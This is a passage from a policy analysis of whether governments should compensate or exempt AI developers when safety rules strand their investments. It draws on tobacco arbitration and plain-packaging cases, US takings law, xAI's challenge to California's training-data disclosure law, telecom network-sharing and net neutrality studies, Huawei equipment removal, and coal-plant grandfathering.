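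A government may find it harder to justify a rule on AI than Uruguay did to justify its tobacco rules. The arbitrators did not require Uruguay to carry out its own studies, because it could rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and the research behind it. Governments have no comparable treaty on frontier AI, and experts disagree much more about its dangers than about those of smoking. A tribunal might still defer to a government that acted in good faith, but a government that banned models above some level of ability would need better records of its reasons than Uruguay kept.

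Gary Born, the arbitrator Philip Morris appointed, agreed that Uruguay could regulate tobacco and did not dissent on expropriation. But he thought the rule allowing only one version of each brand was arbitrary, and part of his dissent concerned Uruguay's records. Officials first included the rule in a draft on July 28, 2008, and the minister adopted it three weeks later. When Philip Morris asked for documents about the decision, Uruguay produced six, none of which mentioned the rule.

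Born also thought that Uruguay's courts had denied the company justice over the 80% warnings. The Supreme Court upheld the underlying law because it read the law as not letting the government demand more than 50%. The separate administrative court then upheld the government's 80% decree because it read the law as allowing it. The company had lost on opposite readings of the same law, and Born found that it had no way to bring the constitutional question back to the Supreme Court. The majority called this outcome unusual, even surprising, but not serious enough to breach the treaty. As in East Kilbride, the company's best arguments were about how the state had behaved and did not depend on the size of its investment.

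The case took more than six years. Philip Morris reported costs of $16.9m and Uruguay $10.3m, together more than the compensation Philip Morris was seeking. The arbitrators ordered the company to pay $7m of Uruguay's costs and all the fees of the tribunal and ICSID, so Uruguay won but still paid about $3.3m of its own costs. Uruguay suggested that the case had deterred other countries, including Ecuador, from copying its rule. Born replied that there was no independent evidence of this. If Uruguay was right, a claim can delay regulation even when it fails, especially in a small country.

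Philip Morris also brought a claim against Australia, the first country to require plain packaging (a standard drab design without logos or brand colours). The Australian government announced the policy in April 2010. In February 2011 a Philip Morris company in Hong Kong acquired the Australian business and then claimed under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In December 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, because the main purpose of the reorganisation was to gain the treaty's protection in a dispute the company could already foresee. They therefore did not decide whether Australia owed compensation. An AI company that moved the ownership of its data centres abroad after a government had announced a compute limit would risk the same result.

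### Compensation for plain packaging in Britain

Britain introduced plain packaging in May 2016, and several tobacco companies argued that the government owed them compensation for their trade marks. Mr Justice Green rejected their claims in the High Court case *R (British American Tobacco (UK) Limited) v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision later that year.

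Courts applying the European Convention on Human Rights require a state that expropriates property to pay full compensation except in exceptional circumstances, but a state that only controls how the owner uses the property must pay only where a fair balance between public and private interests requires it. To judge the balance, courts consider the importance of the public interest, the economic effect on the owner, any transitional protection, and whether the government made the rules in a reasonable way.

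The tobacco companies still owned their trade marks and could still print brand names on packs, so Green held that the government had only controlled their use. He found that a fair balance did not require compensation. The companies had no complaint about the transitional arrangements, the government had consulted them at length, and the rules would not put them out of business. Australia's High Court had reached a similar result in 2012. Australia's constitution requires just terms when the government acquires property, and most of the judges held that the government had acquired nothing, even though they accepted that the law stripped the trade marks of their real value.

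The British companies also failed to show what they would lose. They told the court that the cost would run into billions of pounds, but British American Tobacco's expert, Weston Anson, had based that claim on nine documents, none of them internal company records. He thought one of the most useful ways to value a brand was to add up what its owner had spent on it, including past marketing. That would have measured past spending rather than the loss, but he did not apply this or any of the other methods he listed. By their final submissions, the companies conceded that "The marks have not been valued."

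As an economist would recommend, the government's assessment tried to estimate how much less premium brands would earn in future from branding the companies had already paid for, a loss that corresponds to the $4bn in the data-centre example. It put the total cost of plain packaging at £5.2bn and the benefits at £30bn.

Green added that he would have refused compensation even if there had been an expropriation, because the circumstances were exceptional. He knew of no precedent for compensating an owner who could no longer use its property to promote a health epidemic. When building rules prohibited asbestos, its manufacturers received nothing, even though expensive plant might have lost its value. The maker of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, also received nothing for its wasted research and investment.

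The companies' barrister, David Anderson, called this "The Myth of Tobacco Exceptionalism". He argued that tobacco was legal and that companies could register trade marks for uranium, cocaine and rocket launchers. Green was not persuaded, but the objection is stronger for AI, because cigarettes harm people when used as intended and most uses of AI models do not. Green's reasoning would cover a ban on a model that helped people make pathogens, but would apply much less well to a compute limit that idled harmless data centres.

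European judges have sometimes ordered governments to compensate investors. In a Turkish case that Green discussed, the owners had an official licence to build a hotel, which turned out to be on a public beach. A year later the authorities revoked the licence and ordered the hotel's demolition. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the demolition was in the public interest but awarded full compensation. Green said that a court could compensate wasted spending after a change of position like this, but that the British government had not changed its position on cigarette packs in that way.

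A business that sells a harmful product can still win in court. In *Vékony v Hungary* (2015), a shopkeeper won his case after a reform took away his right to sell tobacco. He won because the reform had put him out of business and the new licensing system treated small shops like his unfairly.

These cases suggest that licensing would give AI developers better legal claims than a general rule would. If a regulator authorised a training run in advance, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and later refused to let the developer release the model, the developer could point to an official decision about its own project, much as the hotel's owners did. The regulator could weaken that claim by stating in the authorisation which test results would lead to a refusal, because the developer would then have spent its money knowing the terms.

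### Reliance on a lenient regulator

American companies do most of the spending on frontier AI, so American law matters most. A federal agency that changes a policy must explain its decision and consider people's serious reliance interests, meaning the substantial commitments they made because of the old policy. Courts check that it did so, but the agency can still make the change. Congress has no such duty when it passes a law.

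The Supreme Court limited this protection in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration had extended tobacco regulation to e-cigarettes, so companies could not legally sell them without its authorisation. The agency gave manufacturers time to apply and mostly left products on sale in the meantime. In 2021 it rejected applications from two makers of flavoured liquids, saying they had not shown that flavoured products helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the danger of attracting young people.

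The companies argued that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. The Court unanimously found the agency's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance on the main points in dispute, but sent a question about the companies' marketing plans back to a lower court. The companies also argued that they had expected more lenient treatment because they sold bottled liquids, and the agency's 2020 guidance gave priority to acting against flavoured cartridges. The Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

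AI developers have one advantage over the e-cigarette makers because their products have been legal to sell. But a company that built data centres because it expected the Trump administration to regulate lightly had only that expectation to rely on, since no agency had approved its plans. Its argument would be much stronger if an agency had told it in writing that a particular safety design was adequate, then reversed that decision after the company had built to that design.

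### When a rule becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A regulatory taking is a rule that burdens property so heavily that the government must compensate the owner as if it had seized the property. Telephone and coal companies have brought such claims. Courts usually apply a test from a case about a railway station.

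In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the owners, how far it interfered with their "distinct investment-backed expectations", and what kind of government action it was. It ruled that the refusal was not a taking. The owners could go on using the station as they had for 65 years, and the Court accepted that they could still earn a reasonable return on their investment.

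Past spending affects whether an owner earns a reasonable return, although it has no role in the economic analysis. Suppose two data centres would each earn $8bn under the safety rule, but one cost $5bn to build and the other $10bn. The rule costs each owner $4bn, but only the first makes a profit. The second could argue that the rule had denied it any reasonable return, but it would be unlikely to win on that ground alone, because American courts have allowed much heavier losses when a rule prevents harm.

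In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer had built his brewery before Kansas prohibited making alcohol. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the owner of a brickyard had started work before Los Angeles expanded to include his land and then banned brickmaking in the neighbourhood. The Supreme Court ruled against both men. Their losses, and those of the data centre's owner under the mild and harsh rules described earlier, were as follows:

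| Property | Value without the rule | Value with the rule | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kansas brewery | $10,000 | $2,500 | 75% |
| Los Angeles brickyard | $800,000 | $60,000 | 92.5% |
| Data centre, mild rule | $12bn | $8bn | 33% |
| Data centre, harsh rule | $12bn | $3bn | 75% |

The brewer's equipment was worth little for any other purpose, and an owner with large sunk costs has the same problem. The Court held that a state does not take property when it stops people from using it in ways that harm the community.

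Both cases are more than a century old, and the Court has since become more protective of landowners. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it held that a government generally has to pay if a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. But Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court distinguished land from goods. Because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, he wrote, owners of goods should know that a new rule might make their property worthless. By that reasoning, if a compute limit shut down a data centre, its owner would have a better claim for the building than for the chips inside, although the chips usually cost more.

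A developer's expectations would also be open to dispute. Courts give less weight to the expectations of companies in heavily regulated industries, because such companies should expect more regulation. AI developers could reply that their industry was barely regulated when they invested, and the question would then be how much warning they had of new rules.

### xAI and its training data

The AI company xAI has already brought a takings claim, over a disclosure rule rather than a limit on compute. The rule, California's AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to the court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

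xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before then. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it alleges that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. It argues that good training data is central to a model's performance, so developers invest heavily in finding it. LawAI, a research institute, explains that xAI says disclosure would destroy the secrets' economic value. The company also claims that the law is too vague and violates its freedom of speech.

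The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $20m producing safety data about its pesticides, which it had to give to the government. A new law let officials disclose some of the data and use it when evaluating rivals' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. But it held that, whatever the data had cost, Monsanto could have a takings claim only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, because the law at that time had explicitly promised confidentiality.

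xAI has no promise like that from California, but unlike Monsanto it has not been applying for a licence to sell its product. A closer precedent may be a rare victory for tobacco companies. Massachusetts had required them to report the ingredients of each brand so that the state could publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would be a taking, because it would destroy valuable trade secrets and the judges were not convinced that publication would do much for public health. The harmfulness of cigarettes did not defeat the claim. However, AB 2013 asks for a high-level summary, while the Massachusetts law asked for ingredients brand by brand.

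In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the California law while the case continued. According to Loring (2026), a lawyer at the firm Jones Walker, this meant only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the takings claim was too abstract, because xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret. That may be difficult, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their own summaries.

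xAI appealed. According to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, it told the appeals court in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom". The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief supporting greater transparency on July 22, as its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records. The appeal was still pending then, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision before the end of the year.

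### What tobacco companies tell governments

Tobacco companies do not seem to rely much on past investment as an argument outside court either. Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, reviewed 48 articles about the industry's lobbying against marketing rules from 1990 to 2013. They sorted its arguments into four main groups: that a rule would have harmful side effects, that it would be illegal, that it was unnecessary because the industry already behaved responsibly, and that there was too little evidence it would work. Money already invested was not a separate group, though economic losses came under side effects and damage to trade marks came under legal objections.

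*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) draws on research into lobbying against marketing rules and tobacco taxes. It concludes that companies combine their arguments into a single story in which a new policy fails and causes widespread social and economic harm. This story directs attention to people such as shopkeepers and workers. If a tobacco company complained about its own losses, critics could reply that the policy was meant to reduce cigarette sales.

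United States Tobacco made much the same argument when ministers confirmed the ban on Skoal Bandits. In the statement The Herald quoted, the company complained that the ban singled out one kind of tobacco, and that the government had invited it to an area of high unemployment only four years earlier. It did not say how much it had spent there.

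## Do rules made after the networks are built deter new investment? The telecom evidence

Tobacco companies rarely persuaded judges to protect money they had already spent. But even when a government wins in court, investors can decide that its rules are unreliable and stop building. AI safety rules are too few and too recent for a good measurement of that effect. Telecommunications has a longer record, because governments have repeatedly changed the rules for networks that companies had already built, and economists have tried to measure how the companies responded.

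### Renting out the telephone network

Until the 1990s most American households could get local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 set out to end these monopolies. Few newcomers could afford to lay a second wire to every house, so the Act made the existing companies (the incumbents) lease parts of their networks to competitors (the entrants). If the two sides couldn't agree on a rent, state regulators set it, using a method the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose.

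The FCC's method ignored what the incumbents had paid for their networks. State regulators had to work out what each part would cost to provide now with the most efficient technology on the market, taking only the locations of the incumbent's exchange buildings as fixed. In the Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002), Justice David Souter gave the example of a customer's line that would cost $100 to build. Its annual cost would be $20, made up of $10 for interest, $9 for wear and ageing, and $1 for running costs.

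If the incumbent had actually paid $150 for that line, a price based on its own spending would be $29.50 a year, because interest and depreciation would both be 50% higher. The entrant would still pay $20, so the incumbent would fall $9.50 a year short of recovering its costs.

The incumbents said that this would strand their investment, because as equipment got cheaper, rents would fall before they had written off the less efficient equipment they already owned. They also argued that entrants would never build anything if they could always rent at the price of an ideal network.

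The Court upheld the FCC's method seven to one. The incumbents had argued that "cost" in the Act meant what they had spent. Souter replied that a merchant asked about the cost of his goods may quote today's wholesale price, whatever he paid for his stock. The Act also required regulators to set rents without the traditional proceedings that based a utility's prices on its past investment.

On stranding, he pointed out that the FCC had not fixed how quickly incumbents could write off equipment. State regulators could allow a faster write-off or a higher return if an incumbent proved the need. Customers' lines made up about 48% of the network by value, and their technology had hardly changed in decades. He also distrusted the incumbents' accounts, quoting a widely shared estimate that by 1987 telephone companies' books overstated the market value of their investments by $25bn.

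The incumbents warned that rents so far below their spending could amount to a taking. The Court would not decide that in the abstract because the incumbents had not identified any actual rent that was unlawfully low. An incumbent could therefore still challenge a particular rent.

Souter answered the claim that nobody would build by noting that entrants said they had invested $55bn in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and incumbents had invested over $100bn. These totals show that sharing did not stop investment, but not whether it reduced it, since the period included the internet boom. Souter admitted that the Court had no idea whether another pricing method would have produced more investment. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented on pricing, thought the method would weaken everyone's incentive to build or innovate.

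### Why sharing can stop a good project

A sharing rule can deter investment even if the rent covers the full cost of the network. Suppose a new fibre network costs $10bn and has an equal chance of earning $16bn or $8bn. Its expected earnings are $12bn, so a company would build it. If a regulator lets rivals rent the network for a total of $11bn, the rent covers the cost and a 10% profit. When demand is strong, the rivals rent it and the owner earns $11bn instead of $16bn. When demand is weak, they don't, and the owner earns $8bn. Expected earnings fall to $9.5bn, which is less than the network costs, so the company would not build it.

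The owner bears the whole risk of failure, while its rivals can wait to see whether the network succeeds. The regulator could solve this by raising the rent to at least $12bn to compensate the owner for that risk, but it would have to know the odds of failure.

### Measuring the effect in Europe

The European Union also made incumbent phone companies share their networks. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on how many of five access measures it had adopted, such as letting entrants lease a customer's whole line or only the part that carries broadband. They measured investment by changes in the value of the land, buildings and equipment in each company's accounts.

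They estimated that raising the score by 0.5, roughly what the older EU members did between 1997 and 2002, left incumbents with 47% less infrastructure in the long run than they would have had otherwise. Entrants, which were much smaller, had 96% more. The net loss for the EU was €16.4bn, or nearly 23% of the total. Entrants' combined investment rose because there were more of them, but each one seems to have invested less.

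The result depends heavily on the statistical method. A simpler regression showed no significant effect of the rules on investment. The loss of investment appeared only when Grajek and Röller allowed for investment also affecting regulation. They did this using factors that influence the rules but should not directly affect telecom investment, such as the politics of the governing parties and the rules in similar countries.

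They also found evidence of hold-up, because regulators made access easier after incumbents had built more. By their main estimate, doubling an incumbent's infrastructure raised the score by about 0.11, or roughly half of one access measure. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the simpler method gives only about 0.02 and the data they used to isolate changes in incumbents' infrastructure did so weakly.

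The United States had a similar pattern. A study by the economist Robert Crandall, which Grajek and Röller cite, found that rents in 2002 were lower where incumbents had spent more between 1996 and 1999. Regulators may have been taking advantage of money already spent. But dense cities could also explain the pattern, since they attract investment and cost less per line to serve.

Grajek and Röller (2011) told a seminar in Vienna that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, had initiated and supported their research. The company had a clear interest in the findings. Chang, Koski and Majumdar, by contrast, had concluded in 2003 that low rents encouraged incumbents to invest. Grajek and Röller did not study consumer prices, so their results cannot show whether customers lost more from the missing investment than they gained from competition.

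*Net Neutrality, Unbundling, and their Effects on International Investment in Next-Generation Networks* also points to a loss on newer networks, reporting a negative correlation between network sharing and new fibre in Europe. American incumbents could escape much of the problem because the FCC moved away from imposing sharing rules on new broadband networks. This is the reverse of grandfathering, since it regulates the old asset and exempts the new one. If companies trust the exemption, the rule takes money from past investors without reducing the return on the next network.

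### Net neutrality and the claims about investment

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC adopted such rules in 2010, but a court struck them down in January 2014. In 2015 the FCC adopted stricter rules and put them on a firmer legal basis by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies.

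Title II mattered to investors because it could allow the government to control prices. The FCC said it would not do that, but a later commission might. The providers' complaint was therefore partly about hold-up, because they feared later price controls as well as the rules themselves.

Hassett and Shapiro (2014) predicted in *The Impact of Title II Regulation of Internet Providers on Their Capital*, published before the decision, that uncertainty about Title II alone could cause a large fall in investment. Supporters of the rules predicted a rise. Briglauer (2024) describes their theory as a "virtuous circle", in which an open internet encourages new online services and so leads providers to build better networks. Economides (2015) added in testimony for a House committee that a provider could profit from selling priority without expanding its network, by reducing the capacity available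 to everyone else.

In December 2017, under new leadership, the FCC voted to repeal the rules, largely because it thought they had reduced investment. The figures available at the time could support either side. The industry association USTelecom put broadband providers' capital spending at $78bn in 2014, $77.5bn in 2015 and $74.8bn in 2016, a fall of about 4% in two years. The campaign group Free Press, which supported the rules, found that listed providers invested 5.3% more in the two years after the FCC adopted the rules than in the two years before. In one widely quoted calculation that showed a fall, AT&T alone accounted for 93% of it.

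A much larger estimate came from George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank opposed to Title II regulation. Benton's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* summarises his finding that telecom investment from 2011 to 2015 was 20% to 30% below what he would have expected, a gap of $30bn to $40bn a year. Most of that period came before the FCC applied Title II to broadband, so Ford was mainly measuring the effect of the threat of regulation. His estimate is hard to believe, because the gap equals about 40% to 50% of what broadband providers spent in 2014. If investors had expected damage on that scale, providers' shares should have fallen sharply in 2015. Crandall found a negative effect on the shares of only three telecom companies, and it didn't last.

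In April 2024 the FCC voted to restore the rules, this time giving more weight to national security and public safety. Opponents again warned that the rules would deter investment. In *For the FCC, a Cautionary Tale of EU 'Open Internet' Rules*, Briglauer urged the commission to learn from Europe, where he said such rules had slowed fibre rollout.

On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules. It held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC had no power to regulate providers as telecommunications carriers. The FCC had won the 2002 case about rents partly because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, so the appeals judges interpreted the Act themselves. Because the providers won on the meaning of the law, the court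 did not have to decide whether the rules reduced investment.

### Why the studies disagree

Two later studies with more years of data reached different conclusions. *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2022) compared 32 OECD countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that net neutrality rules reduced the number of new fibre connections by 22% to 25%. *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (Hooton) compared American telecom companies with companies in other industries from 2009 to 2018 and found no significant effect from either the 2010 or the 2015 rules.

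| | Briglauer and colleagues | Hooton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of investment | New fibre connections | Capital spending not yet paid for |
| Comparison | Countries with and without rules | Telecom and other US companies |
| Rules studied | Any binding net neutrality rule | US rules of 2010 and 2015 |
| Estimated effect | 22–25% fewer connections, a year later | No significant change |

Fibre connections are the better measure, because the dispute is about whether companies build networks. Hooton used an accounting item called "capital expenditures incurred but not yet paid", which he took to show new investment decisions. Ford (2019), in *Statistical Negligence in Title II Impact Analysis*, objected that it shows only unpaid bills. If a homeowner ordered a $2,000 deck and paid $1,500 up front, the item would record only the remaining $500. CenturyLink was spending about $800m a quarter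 in 2017 but had about $200m in this account.

Ford also reported that AT&T and Verizon were missing from Hooton's data. The two companies invested an estimated $34bn in the United States in 2017, more than any others. A study of American telecom investment that omits them is weak evidence about the industry.

Even if the measure were sound, Hooton's result would be too imprecise to settle the question. He estimated that the 2015 rules reduced the average company's figure by $4.4m a quarter, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about $98m to a rise of about $90m. The average telecom company's figure was only $61m, so his finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out a very large fall or a very large rise.

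The evidence for a fall in fibre investment is stronger, but it also has problems. Briglauer and colleagues describe their main estimate as significant at the 5% level, but in their table it meets only the looser 10% standard. A method designed to correct a known bias in this kind of data gave an estimate of similar size that was not statistically significant. They found no significant effect in the year a country introduced its rules or when it first announced them. A delayed effect makes sense because companies plan fibre networks years ahead, but investors who look ahead should react to the announcement.

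They also ran a check that used countries' politics to separate the effect of the rules from other causes. It implies that the rules reduced new connections by 43% to 58%, which seems too large an effect for a rule that mostly stopped providers from charging websites. The check could not control for events that affected every country in the same year, so the estimate may include the effect of a wider slowdown.

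Most of the countries that adopted rules were in the EU, which legislated for all its members in 2015. Much of the estimated effect may therefore come from one decision, and other changes in Europe around that time could distort the estimate. The study also treats a transparency requirement the same as a ban on paid priority. Of the countries studied, only Australia and New Zealand never had any rules, and both governments were paying for national broadband networks.

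Both studies could be right, because they cover different rules. American providers had reason to expect that the 2015 rules might not last, and those rules were gone in less than three years. European providers faced rules that looked permanent. A company planning a network to last several decades would respond more to the European rules.

Many of the people making these claims had money at stake. Hooton was chief economist of the Internet Association, an internet-company trade group that supported the rules. He had already written the association's *An Empirical Investigation of the Impacts of Net Neutrality*, which found no harm to investment, and he later acknowledged problems with some of its data. Ford said that the FCC's 2017 conclusion about investment rested largely on research by his own think tank. The Phoenix Center (2017) rightly noted that if the rules had no effect on investment,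 they also did not produce the rise that supporters had promised.

### Tearing out Huawei and ZTE equipment

Governments have ordered telecom operators to remove working equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because China might use it for spying or sabotage. These orders go further than network sharing and net neutrality rules, which left companies' equipment in place. They are also closer to an AI safety rule, because they aim to prevent harm.

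In the United States, the FCC required carriers that receive federal telephone subsidies to remove the equipment, and a law passed in March 2020 set up a fund for smaller carriers. These carriers asked for about $5.6bn. The FCC approved $4.98bn of costs, but Congress had provided only $1.9bn, so carriers at first got about 40 cents for each approved dollar. In May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that about 40% of the carriers in the programme needed more money to complete the work, and the FCC kept extending deadlines. In December 2024 Congress let the commission borrow up to $3.08bn to fill the gap and repay it from the sale of radio licences.

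Britain gave operators time to comply but no general compensation. In July 2020 the government banned them from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated this decision and earlier restrictions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2bn. BT, one of the largest operators, said the long deadline would let it absorb the cost within the £500m it had already set aside for a milder rule announced six months earlier. The government later extended the deadline for removing Huawei from the core of operators' networks, the part that manages calls and data, by almost a year, to the end of 2023.

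The EU began in 2020 with recommendations that member states could apply as they liked, and many did little. German operators agreed in July 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE from their core networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese management software in the rest of their 5G networks by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules that would give mobile operators three years to phase out a supplier's key components once the EU had listed it as high-risk.

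British operators had a better claim to compensation than American carriers but got less. A committee of the US House of Representatives warned American companies against Huawei and ZTE in 2012, yet Congress paid the carriers that bought from them. British operators had used Huawei for years with the government's knowledge, and a centre set up in 2010 inspected the equipment for security risks, but they were given only time to comply. One reason may be that many of the American carriers were small rural companies that might otherwise have shut down parts of their networks, while the main British operators were large enough to cover the cost themselves.

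The American experience also shows that promising to reimburse carriers does not ensure quick removal of equipment if the funding falls short. The carriers had to keep serving customers while they replaced the equipment, so underfunding left the security risk in place for longer. The British operators had no reimbursement to wait for.

Redoing work caused most of the delay to 5G in Britain, so the delay does not show that operators became less willing to invest. The orders probably did make operators choose suppliers more carefully. That is also deterrence, but the kind Kaplow thought desirable, because governments wanted operators to stop buying from high-risk suppliers.

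### Sharing an asset and making it safer

The best evidence of deterrence in telecommunications therefore concerns rules that take revenue from a network's owner and give it to competitors or customers. A comparable AI rule would make companies rent chips to rivals at a regulated price. Most proposed safety rules, such as requirements to test models or report large training runs, would instead add a cost. In the fibre example, a safety rule that cost the owner $0.5bn regardless of demand would reduce expected earnings from $12bn to $11.5bn, and the company would still build.

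The Huawei orders show that a safety rule can also be expensive, especially if it comes after operators have installed the equipment. But those operators could replace the equipment and keep selling the same service, while a limit on total compute might leave an AI company with no such substitute.

A capability ceiling has a different purpose from a sharing rule but a similar effect on investment. It would affect developers most when their models turned out to be very capable, which is when they would expect to earn the most. Suppose the $10bn project in the example were a data centre, and a ceiling limited its earnings to $11bn in the good case and left the $8bn case unchanged. Expected earnings would again be $9.5bn, and the company would not build. The telecom studies are therefore more relevant to ceilings than to testing rules. They cannot show whether the lost investment would be worth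 having, which depends on how much harm the more capable models would have done.

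## Who should bear the loss, and what do exemptions cost? Coal and power plants

Governments that restricted coal had to decide what to do about power stations that companies had already built. The United States exempted old plants from its strictest pollution limits. Germany paid owners to close theirs, while the Netherlands banned coal and refused to pay. The German company RWE owned plants in both countries, so we can compare how the two governments treated the same investor.

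### The American exemption

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how much of it new power plants could emit. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25m to $150m to install and up to $2m a year to run. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

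Congress expected the exemption to run out by itself. Lawmakers thought a plant lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

Owners had a reason to keep exempt boilers running, as the theory of exemptions predicts. Bialek and colleagues describe a court case in which a representative of Duke Energy admitted that by the late 1980s some of the company's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned their parts rather than scrapping the plants, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

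Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) made an early estimate of the delay, using data from 44 privately owned utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that regulation made the average utility's equipment 3.29 years older, an increase of 24.6%. They measured regulation by how much each state's air-quality agency spent, so the estimate covers strict regulation in general and is weaker evidence about the exemption than people often assume.

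Nelson also found that the ageing of the plants had no significant effect on emissions, and that emissions would have been 34.6% higher without regulation. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, suggests that age mattered little because coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so an older plant may not have been dirtier than a newer one. Nelson's data also end in 1983, by which time few plants with compulsory scrubbers could have opened.

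The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compared exempt boilers directly with regulated ones, allowing for state pollution rules. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in any year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. If that means a fall from 4% to 1.6%, about 72 of 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. Scrubbers are expensive to operate, so a utility with both kinds of plant saves money by running the dirty one first.

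The cost to the public is much less certain. The published study estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5bn a year, whereas the 2022 draft estimated it at $65bn for 1998 alone. The estimated effects on retirement and running hours changed far less and have the same direction in both versions.

Richard Revesz, one of the study's co-authors, and Jack Lienke call the exemption the Clean Air Act's "tragic flaw" in their book *Struggling for Air*, which they summarise in Power Magazine's *Learning from the Clean Air Act's Tragic Flaw*. The national standards did not limit emissions from old plants, and the government took decades to regulate them by other routes. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over pollution that crosses state lines, but the agency did not use it until 1996. Limits on mercury from old plants came only under the Obama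 administration. Coal's defenders called these rules a "war on coal", but Revesz and Lienke see them as belatedly finishing a job that Congress left half done in 1970.

They do not think the exemption made the law a failure, since emissions of six common pollutants fell by more than two-thirds between 1970 and 2013. They would still allow some relief for old plants, but want legislators to think hard about how much to give and for how long.

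Congress might not have been able to pass the law without the exemption. Stavins explains that legislators like exemptions because owners of existing plants can organise against a rule, while companies that have not yet built anything have nobody to represent them. In the 1960s, California's car owners defeated a plan to make them retrofit their cars, and the buyers of future cars had no such lobby. Existing firms may even favour strict rules for newcomers, since the rules keep competitors out. If the choice in 1970 was between a law with an exemption and no law, the exemption was probably justified, though an end date would have greatly reduced the harm it caused.

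How long the damage lasts depends on how long the exempt assets last. Stavins describes how the 1981 American emissions standards for new cars raised prices and cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years, so people kept older, dirtier cars. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years, but within six years they had fallen below what they would have been without the standards, because the old cars had been scrapped. In lifespan, AI chips are closer to cars, and data-centre buildings are closer to power plants.

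### Paying for stranded costs in the 1990s

American utilities faced a different threat in the 1990s, when governments began to let customers buy electricity from competing suppliers. With state regulators' approval, many utilities had built expensive nuclear plants or signed long contracts for costly power. If customers left for cheaper suppliers, the utilities would not recover the money. In 1995 the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated these stranded costs at $135bn over ten years.

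The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale electricity trade, issued Order 888 in April 1996. The order made utilities carry rivals' power over their transmission lines on fair terms. It also let a utility charge a departing wholesale customer for the costs that its departure stranded, provided that the utility had reasonably expected to go on serving that customer. FERC calculated the charge as

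(*R* − *M*) × *L*

where *R* is the yearly revenue the utility would have received from the customer, *M* is what it could earn by selling the same power on the market, and *L* is the number of years it could have expected the customer to stay. Suppose a town pays its utility $50m a year for power that would sell elsewhere for $35m, and the utility could have expected it to stay for five more years. The town can leave, but it owes $75m.

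FERC's formula measured how much more the utility earned from the customer than it could have earned from the next best use of the power, which is a quasi-rent. The formula did not include the construction cost of the utility's plants, though the utility still had to show that its costs were legitimate and prudent.

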